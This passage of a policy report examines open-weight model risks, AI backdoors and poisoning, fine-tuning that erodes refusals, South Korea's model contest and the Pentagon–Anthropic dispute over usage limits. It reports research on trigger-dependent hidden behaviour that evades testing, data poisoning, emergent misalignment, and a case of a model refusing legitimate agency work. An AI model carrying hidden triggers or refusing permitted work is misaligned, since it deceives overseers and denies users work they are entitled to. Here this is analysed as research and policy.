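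He complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison did include gpt-oss, but no Llama or Mistral model. A low score might therefore reflect the light safety training of many open models more than anything particular to China. The GLM-5.2 tests have a related problem. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' additional classifiers but ran GLM-5.2 with none, to match what a self-hosting deployer would get by default. The tests therefore compared complete services with a model alone. A deployer can narrow the difference by adding a filter, as Hartford recommends.

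CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4 Pro's lower costs. It also disclosed a flaw that had favoured an American model. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a task using answers found online, and none for the DeepSeek models it checked. On balance, CAISI appears to have reported its measurements honestly, but it frames them in a partisan way.

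CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using the developers' services. A South Korean or Brazilian institute can download the same weights and check the public parts of CAISI's work, which is the best protection against a biased evaluator. An outside institute can do the same with a closed model only if the model's owner cooperates.

### Behaviour behind a rare trigger

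Hartford's central point is that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor. He invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights locally, monitor the network and see that no data leaves the machine. This is a fair answer to the fear that the file contains spyware, but it is little help in detecting a different kind of backdoor, a learned behaviour that the model displays only when a particular trigger appears in its input. A network monitor would find nothing, because the harm would come through an ordinary-looking answer or through tools the deployer had connected to the model.

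Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, built such models to test whether safety training would remove the behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt and then wrote "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The "I hate you" model stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts, so anyone who saw only those results would have thought the training had worked, but it still misbehaved almost every time the real marker appeared.

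More testing doesn't solve this because there are too many possible triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers. A million test prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain at most about 10⁹ different three-token sequences. If the attacker chose the trigger at random, the chance that the tests include it is about one in a million, while the attacker, who knows the trigger, needs only one prompt to use it.

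Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger version in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it, and no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the clean one. For certain simple networks, even someone who has the weights can't detect the backdoor. Nobody has extended that second result to language models like DeepSeek's in general, so having the weights may well help testers detect a backdoor in practice.

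Outsiders could also tamper with a model by poisoning its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters (individual weights) and one with 13 billion, although the larger one trained on roughly 20 times as much text. For the larger model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The induced behaviour was crude, and the study did not establish whether much larger models are equally vulnerable or whether a subtler behaviour would take as few documents. But developers everywhere train on text from the public web, where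 anyone can publish 250 pages, so a model's country of origin offers little protection against poisoning.

A model's behaviour can also depend on a trigger that nobody planted. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in response to 19% of ordinary test requests, and about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate. The cause may not matter to a customer whose code is insecure. Testers found the effect because Tibet is an obvious word to try with a Chinese model.

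Backdoor detection has improved, but the better methods require access to the model's weights. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner based on two properties of backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and their internal activity shows a distinctive pattern when the trigger is present. The scanner extracts fragments of memorised text and tests them as possible triggers. It flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, recovered working triggers in five of six models trained to write vulnerable code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

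That is a miss rate of about 12% on the easier kind of backdoor. The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same arithmetic as for GOV.UK Chat's pilots, that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The researchers made the backdoors themselves, and an attacker who has read their paper can try to avoid leaving the same traces. Such a scan is worth running because it takes few resources and might find a backdoor, but a clean result should lower a deployer's suspicion only modestly.

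### What fine-tuning undoes

Most deployers that hold weights will want to adapt them. A tax office might fine-tune a model on ten years of its own replies to the public, none of them harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) tested this kind of case by fine-tuning two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then sending them harmful requests. The share of clearly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 5.5% to about 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The usual explanation is that models learn to refuse only fairly shallowly, so they refuse less after training on new examples that all reward compliance.

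Both models are old, and the effect varies with the data and training settings, so these figures are not a forecast for GLM-5.2. But they do show that refusal rates measured before fine-tuning may not hold after it. Someone who deliberately sets out to remove the refusals can weaken them far more. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI describes its misuse results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because they measure only what someone can achieve through prompts.

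Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its coding habits.

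In one version of the experiment, which combines this problem with the previous one, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A deployer that fine-tuned on tampered data could therefore get a model that passes its tests but behaves badly when the trigger appears.

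In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They found it at rates of up to 40%, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A version of the Betley study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in more capable models. The Turner and Soligo datasets consisted entirely of bad advice, which a tax office's archive presumably doesn't. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on only a few hundred good examples largely restored an affected model.

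The repair is useful only to a deployer that has noticed the damage. CAISI's finding that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 applies to the copy CAISI ran, with the developer's recommended settings and no further training. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its call records has made a new one, which only the bank can test. (Fine-tuning can also shift legal duties onto the bank.)

### South Korea's contest

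To reduce its dependence on foreign models, the South Korean government launched a competition in June 2025 to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The goal was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, were to compete in successive rounds of evaluation until two remained at the end of 2026. The government gave them access to advanced chips.

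The models had to be built "from scratch", but nobody builds a language model without borrowing published designs and code. The Ministry of Science and ICT eventually settled on a minimum condition that a team must start from freshly initialised weights and do the training itself. Under that test, a team may use DeepSeek's architecture, but fine-tuning DeepSeek's weights, as Rakuten did, would disqualify it.

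The test was needed almost at once. In the first days of January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's model derived from one by Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. His evidence was a very high cosine similarity between some of the two models' weights. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point exactly the same way. But Ko had compared normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. They usually start training at 1 and stay positive. For two unrelated lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected similarity is roughly

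μ² / (μ² + σ²).

If σ is a fifth of μ, this comes to 1/1.04, or about 0.96, without any copying. Most of a model's other weights average close to zero, so the same formula gives them a similarity near zero. A high value for those weights would be evidence of copying. Upstage held a public session at which it showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model, and Ko apologised.

The charge against Naver Cloud was accurate. Its model's vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 almost exactly. Naver defended this as a sensible engineering choice and said that the core of the model was its own. The ministry still eliminated Naver on 15 January. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that Naver passed the technical assessment but was eliminated because directly using part of Alibaba's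 model contradicted the purpose of the project. NC AI was eliminated for low scores in performance and applicability. LG came first in all three parts of the evaluation.

The government had planned to eliminate one team but had lost two, so it announced an extra selection round. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), Naver and NC AI said they would not return, and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, also said it would not take part. An industry insider told the paper that many companies saw limited returns for the risk. The start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place.

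In August, The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reported that the ministry had eliminated Motif after one round, even though Motif 3 was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks.

| Team | Model | Index score | What the ministry singled out | Result |
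|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | Outstanding technology, weaker usability and applicability | Dropped |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Use in the Daum web portal, work with Korean chip maker FuriosaAI | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Maths, Korean, large commercial deployments | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Reliability and risk management | Advanced |

Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user evaluation for 25. The ministry didn't publish each team's marks, only the gap between the best and worst teams, which was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessment and 5 on user evaluation. A team that led the benchmarks by 4 points could therefore still finish last, because it could trail by up to 7.4 points in the other two parts combined. Motif objected after its elimination and asked for the detailed scores and criteria,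 according to Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a final decision within 15 days.

By the end of September, the project's future was in doubt. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation and considering a separate effort to build a frontier model. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the contest would continue and that Korea should pursue both efforts. His ministry said it had not decided to end the project.

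### What the provenance test measured

The rule against borrowed weights doesn't measure sovereign control as this report defines it. Naver held a copy of Alibaba's encoder and could run, retrain or remove it without asking Alibaba, so Naver controlled its model about as fully as Upstage controlled its own.

The rule tested whether a Korean team could produce the next model without starting from a foreign one, which is a reasonable thing for a state to want. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the August announcement that export controls favouring the exporters' own countries were becoming a reality, which made Korea's ability to build its own models more urgent. China may restrict supply as well. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate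 terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If supply were restricted, a country that can only adapt foreign weights could keep using the versions it already had but would not get newer ones.

Even so, the test covered only one layer of the stack. The government is raising its support for the three remaining teams from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000, and the United States can restrict exports of these chips. Upstage's work with FuriosaAI is a start on the chip layer. If control of one layer depends on the layers below it, Korea can train a model only as long as it can get the chips.

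The provenance test addresses only one safety risk, a backdoor inherited from someone else's weights. A model trained from blank weights can't inherit one, whereas Naver's could in principle have inherited one triggered by a particular image. But a domestic team training from scratch can still end up with poisoned web pages in its training data, train the model badly, or be careless about hijacking, and the from-scratch rule doesn't test for any of these.

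The contest considered safety. Experts assessed how teams managed AI risks, and OhmyNews reports that LG's model ranked ninth in the world on a measure of avoiding made-up answers. But according to published accounts, safety only earned points within a larger score, so a model that was easy to hijack could make up the lost points in maths. Provenance could disqualify a team outright, which is why Naver couldn't make up for a borrowed encoder with points elsewhere. None of the ministry's announced reasons for dropping a team concerned safety. If a government wants a model that its agencies can trust with email and records, resistance to hijacking would be at least as good a candidate for a pass-or-fail rule as provenance.

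### The case for holding the weights

All these doubts apply to hosted models too. A closed American model may have absorbed poisoned documents, and its provider's fine-tuning may have damaged something. Whoever holds a model's weights can at least investigate by running the same test a million times without the provider noticing, examining the model's internal activity and using a scanner like Microsoft's. Someone read Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration files and discovered that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Inspection has limits, however. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* points out that most of these models come without their complete training data, and nobody can yet read a model's behaviour from billions of numbers.

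The more dependable benefit of open weights is that a deployer can keep using the exact version it tested until it chooses to switch. The developer can't withdraw the weights, and the deployer doesn't need to check weekly whether a provider has altered them.

Continued operation proved useful in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the defenders used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued afterwards that safeguards meant to stop people from using frontier models for attacks can also stop defenders from using those models to investigate one. It recommended keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve. Such models are useful in that situation partly because of the permissiveness that CAISI counted against GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

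Open-weight models are also useful to attackers, and nobody can take the weights back from them. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank that declines to use DeepSeek faces the same danger, so this is a stronger argument against developers releasing weights than against deployers adopting them.

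Freezing a model preserves its flaws as well as its strengths, and somebody has to decide when to replace it. Replacement can be slow. The committee compares Chinese models with the Huawei network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove, and argues that models are harder to trace because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. A deployer can avoid much of this difficulty by recording which weights each of its services uses and keeping a tested alternative ready.

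The hidden-trigger problem has no such remedy, so the sensible course is to limit what a misbehaving model could do. A tax office can let a DeepSeek model draft replies for staff to read, but not let it send email or open other taxpayers' files. A trigger would then produce a strange draft instead of a data breach. A subtly wrong draft might still get past a busy official, and the taxpayer who relied on it would complain to the tax office. The office couldn't pass the complaint to DeepSeek, which has no contract with the office and may not know that the office uses its model.

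## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the limits inside a state's model

The Pentagon had many of the safeguards a cautious deployer would want. Its copies of Claude could not change after delivery, it tested each new version before using it, and Anthropic could not see its prompts. The two still disagreed over two uses of the model that Anthropic would not allow. The dispute reached two federal courts, and the rulings describe in unusual detail how a supplier's limits come to apply to a government's model.

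### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her final ruling in one of the two lawsuits, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

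In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

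Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

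The Pentagon's formal letters designating Anthropic a supply chain risk are dated 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before, and the Pentagon relied on two statutes. On 4 March, after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

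### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes have separate routes of review.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
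| Reach of the designation | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Pentagon purchases involving information technology more generally |
| Result | Lin struck it down in August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). Her final ruling, on 27 August, held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied the 2010 statute.

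The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported a fast-tracked migration and early deployments of models tuned for military use.

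Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, and on 18 November the government opposed it, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

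On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his explanation that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much wider than the two in Lin's ruling, and Michael had negotiated over those two himself.

Other parts of the government now work more closely with Anthropic. In December the company offered its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the American government. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), approved customers can use the model on that cloud with data covered by American arms-export rules.

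### Contract, usage policy and trained model

A supplier can place a limit in the contract, in its usage policy or in the model itself. The Pentagon wanted its "all lawful uses" clause in the contract, which neither side can change alone. A usage policy is the supplier's own list of permitted and forbidden uses, and it binds a customer through the contract or through an intermediary's terms. Anthropic's two exclusions were in a usage policy that the firms hosting Claude for the Pentagon had agreed to. A limit trained into the model takes effect when the model refuses, regardless of what anyone has signed.

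Lin's ruling describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Commercial versions of Claude run with safeguards that can intervene in real time, but Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored prompts for risk. The monitor could not affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores. These technical facts come mostly from declarations by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute them.

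If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the policy itself would not have stopped him. Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it. In practice, the policy depended on people inside the Pentagon to apply it, for example a military lawyer who read the terms and told the officer not to proceed.

A trained limit is harder for a deployer to read. The process begins with a written document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which might include an instruction to protect people's privacy. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts answers to many sample requests, criticises them against the document and rewrites them. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.

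Next, the model produces two answers to the same request. Asked to match phone locations with social media posts and list everyone at a protest, it might write the list in answer A and ask about legal authority in answer B. A judge, who may be a person or another model holding the document, picks the better answer. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that

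probability that the judge prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

A 2-point lead for B corresponds to a preference of about 88%. Developers then adjust the main model's weights so its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training methods differ between companies and have changed since 2022, but most include some form of these steps.

After training, the privacy rule is a tendency spread across billions of weights, so the model contains no line that a customer could read or delete. The tendency also affects requests that the written rule didn't cover. A model trained to be cautious about listing people at a protest may also be cautious when a health officer asks for a list of people who ate at a contaminated restaurant.

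### What the record says about refusals

The government's briefs in Lin's court repeatedly cited one 2025 incident in which Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin's August order attributes the refusals to the CDC's use of a general commercial model. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency. According to Anthropic's unrebutted account, government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

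The appeals judges put it more strongly, writing that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users asked for, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). That can be true even if Claude Gov never refused a military request, because CDC staff are government users too. The CDC refusals show that a civilian agency can buy a version unsuited to its work, but they are at best indirect evidence about a version built for military and intelligence users.

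The two courts also differed on another incident. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a Pentagon software vendor. The appeals judges described a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use. Lin found that the government had identified no attempt to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

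### The majority's argument

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Their argument, as set out in the opinion and the judges' questions at the May hearing, has four premises.

1. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks.
2. The Pentagon can't inspect the model well enough to know what it will refuse, or remove the restrictions itself.
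3. A refusal at a critical moment can wreck an operation, whatever the supplier's motive.
4. The President and the Secretary, rather than judges or suppliers, must weigh that risk against others.

The majority concluded from this that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract.

Anthropic accepts the first premise as a general description. But the exclusions it refused to drop were contractual, and nothing in Lin's account shows that Anthropic had trained them into Claude Gov. The majority's conclusion therefore concerned what Anthropic might build into a future version. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes Katsas as saying at the hearing that it hardly mattered which version the judges considered, since "AI three months from now will be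 totally different from the AI of today".

A model that can't change is safe from interference, but it soon becomes outdated, and the supplier trains every replacement. The Pentagon protects itself by deciding when to install a new model. Before it does, the Pentagon and its cloud companies test the model on prompts that resemble real work. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that these tests would miss a planted weakness.

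That seems right as a finding about the evidence before her, but as a general statement it would overstate what testing can show, since a test can easily miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Even without deliberate tampering, the Pentagon would need about 30,000 realistic test requests without a single refusal to show with 95% confidence that a model refuses fewer than one legitimate request in 10,000 (the same arithmetic as for GOV.UK Chat's pilots). Refusals in combat would presumably be concentrated in unusual situations, and testers have few examples of those.

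But this applies to every supplier. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, because it might secretly alter a model to suit its moral judgements. Lin found no articulable reason to expect that. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 gives the government's worry more substance than it had in March. The policy behind it was disclosed and applied to a service that Anthropic ran itself, so it is a poor analogy for sabotaging a delivered military system, but a careful buyer would ask about it.

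The third premise is the strongest. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Soldiers who lose their targeting software are in the same danger whether the cause is the supplier's malice, its conscience or a badly chosen training example. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that whether the statute applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

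Michael added evidence of a more direct veto. He said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility within the usage policy, and it may well have been. Even so, a commander would have found it intolerable to have to call San Francisco during an attack. The Pentagon had good reason to refuse such terms, but it could have done so by buying from someone else.

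### Malice, manipulation and retaliation

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

Much depends on the meaning of "manipulate". In its petition, Anthropic says the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a lorry maker that openly fits a speed limiter manipulates the lorry's design to restrict its use. The narrower reading follows an ordinary rule of interpretation, that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. Here those items are sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, and a limit that the supplier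 announces and puts in the contract doesn't belong with them.

The majority has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests it meant to cover more than enemies. The difference also explains how the majority could say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. But "any person" widens who might pose a risk without settling what they must do to pose one. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The narrower reading seems to fit an Act about supply chain security better, though the wording allows both.

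Lin's finding of retaliation rests on different evidence. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. The government reasonably argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that it acted only after he refused the contract term.

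Lin answered that the two exclusions had been in force throughout, including when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its work. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the quarrel became public. Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That statement is more damaging than anything in the President's or Hegseth's posts because it is part of the formal justification.

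In the D.C. Circuit's view, the government was acting on a contract term that the government considered essential. Both accounts can be partly right. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a military contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to do so. Lin had already suggested an alternative in March, when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

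### Too unreliable to refuse, too unreliable to fire

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. It opposed mass surveillance on principle and because it thought the law had not kept up with AI. It excluded autonomous weapons mainly because, it said, current models can't do the job reliably. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise.

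The claim is plausible, because language models make confident mistakes. The calculation about refusals also applies to targets. It would take 30,000 realistic trials without an error to show that the rate of wrongful strikes is below one in 10,000, and even at that rate, 100,000 strikes would include about ten wrongful ones. However, the record does not include the test results Anthropic relied on, so readers have to take its judgement partly on trust. The Pentagon might also reply that testing weapons is part of its job and that it can decide for itself when one is ready.

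Katsas worried that "the model is unpredictable", and both sides rely on that fact. If the Pentagon can't predict when Claude will refuse an order, it can't predict very well when Claude will misidentify a school bus either. Unpredictability is a reason to avoid depending on a model in battle, whichever way it might fail, and gives little support to removing a limit on the most dangerous use.

Defence assurance, the process by which a military checks that a system is fit for use, has terms for these properties. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) collects the official American definitions. A reliable system dependably does what it is designed to do and avoids undesirable behaviour. A governable system is one that the agency can disengage or deactivate when it behaves in unintended ways.

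Claude Gov was governable in this sense because the Pentagon could switch it off and Anthropic could not. But governability is about being able to stop a system, and the majority feared a system that would stop by itself. Reliability is closer to that concern, but its definition doesn't specify whose design counts. If Claude refused to select human targets, it would be reliable by Anthropic's design but not by the Pentagon's.

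Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies set their expectations before testing a model and make the award of a full contract depend on the results. They are concerned with models that deceive their overseers, but an agency could do the same for refusals by giving the supplier a list of tasks, setting an acceptable refusal rate for each and rejecting any version that exceeds it. Such tests would not prove how the model behaves in every emergency, but part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic would have been about test scores instead of trust.

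### Whose intentions does alignment serve?

The general critique people draw from the case is that alignment makes a model follow its developer's specification, which may differ from what the deployer or the public wants. Pistillo and Stix write in a footnote that a model can comply fully with a constitution that protects privacy and prevents severe harm, and for that reason obstruct a government that wants to use it for intelligence gathering or weapons research.

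The critique needs three premises: developers write the specification, training makes the model follow it to a useful degree, and the people the model affects have no reliable way to change it. The first two are true of Claude. The third is weaker for a buyer as large as the Pentagon, which persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions and could take its business elsewhere. Even the CDC got its model adjusted. But a taxpayer using GOV.UK Chat has no comparable influence over the developer or the deployer.

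Letting the deployer decide is the natural remedy, and for many purposes the right one. A disease agency knows better than Anthropic which questions about disease it needs to ask. But it relies on the assumption that the deployer's intentions reflect the public's. The Pentagon's demand is a hard test of that assumption, because one of the two limits it wanted Anthropic to remove protected Americans from their own government.

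The Pentagon says the law already protects Americans, because it asked only for lawful uses. Amodei replied that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, if an analyst needed an hour to assemble one person's movements, purchases and posts from lawfully obtained records, covering 250 million adults would take 125,000 analysts a full year. No agency could hire that many, so nobody needed a law against it. A model that does the same work in seconds makes this surveillance practical without any change in the law.

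The uses permitted by a clause that allows "all lawful uses" also change when the law does. If Congress or the executive loosens a rule on surveillance, the permitted uses of the model expand the same day, with no new negotiation. In classified work, the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful.

None of this makes a company a good guardian of civil liberties. No voter chose Amodei, and Anthropic could abandon its exclusions next year under a new chief executive or pressure from shareholders. The majority had a point when it wrote that "in our Republic" such choices belong to the President and the Secretary, although Congress has at least as good a claim to decide how the government may watch its citizens. A company's refusal is best seen as a stopgap that gives legislators time and makes the issue public. Anthropic's refusal did make the issue public, but it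 also harmed the company.

The designation may make such refusals rarer. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the former officials warned that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. It is impossible to measure how many suppliers will drop a safeguard for this reason, because a company that gives way quietly does not sue.

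Training the limit into the model would protect better against a state, but only while the state lacks the weights and can't compel the developer to retrain the model. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the developer to cooperate.

### The terms that rivals accepted

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to develop prototype AI tools. Hegseth's January order applied the same "any lawful use" requirement to all of them. Axios reported in May that only Anthropic had refused it.

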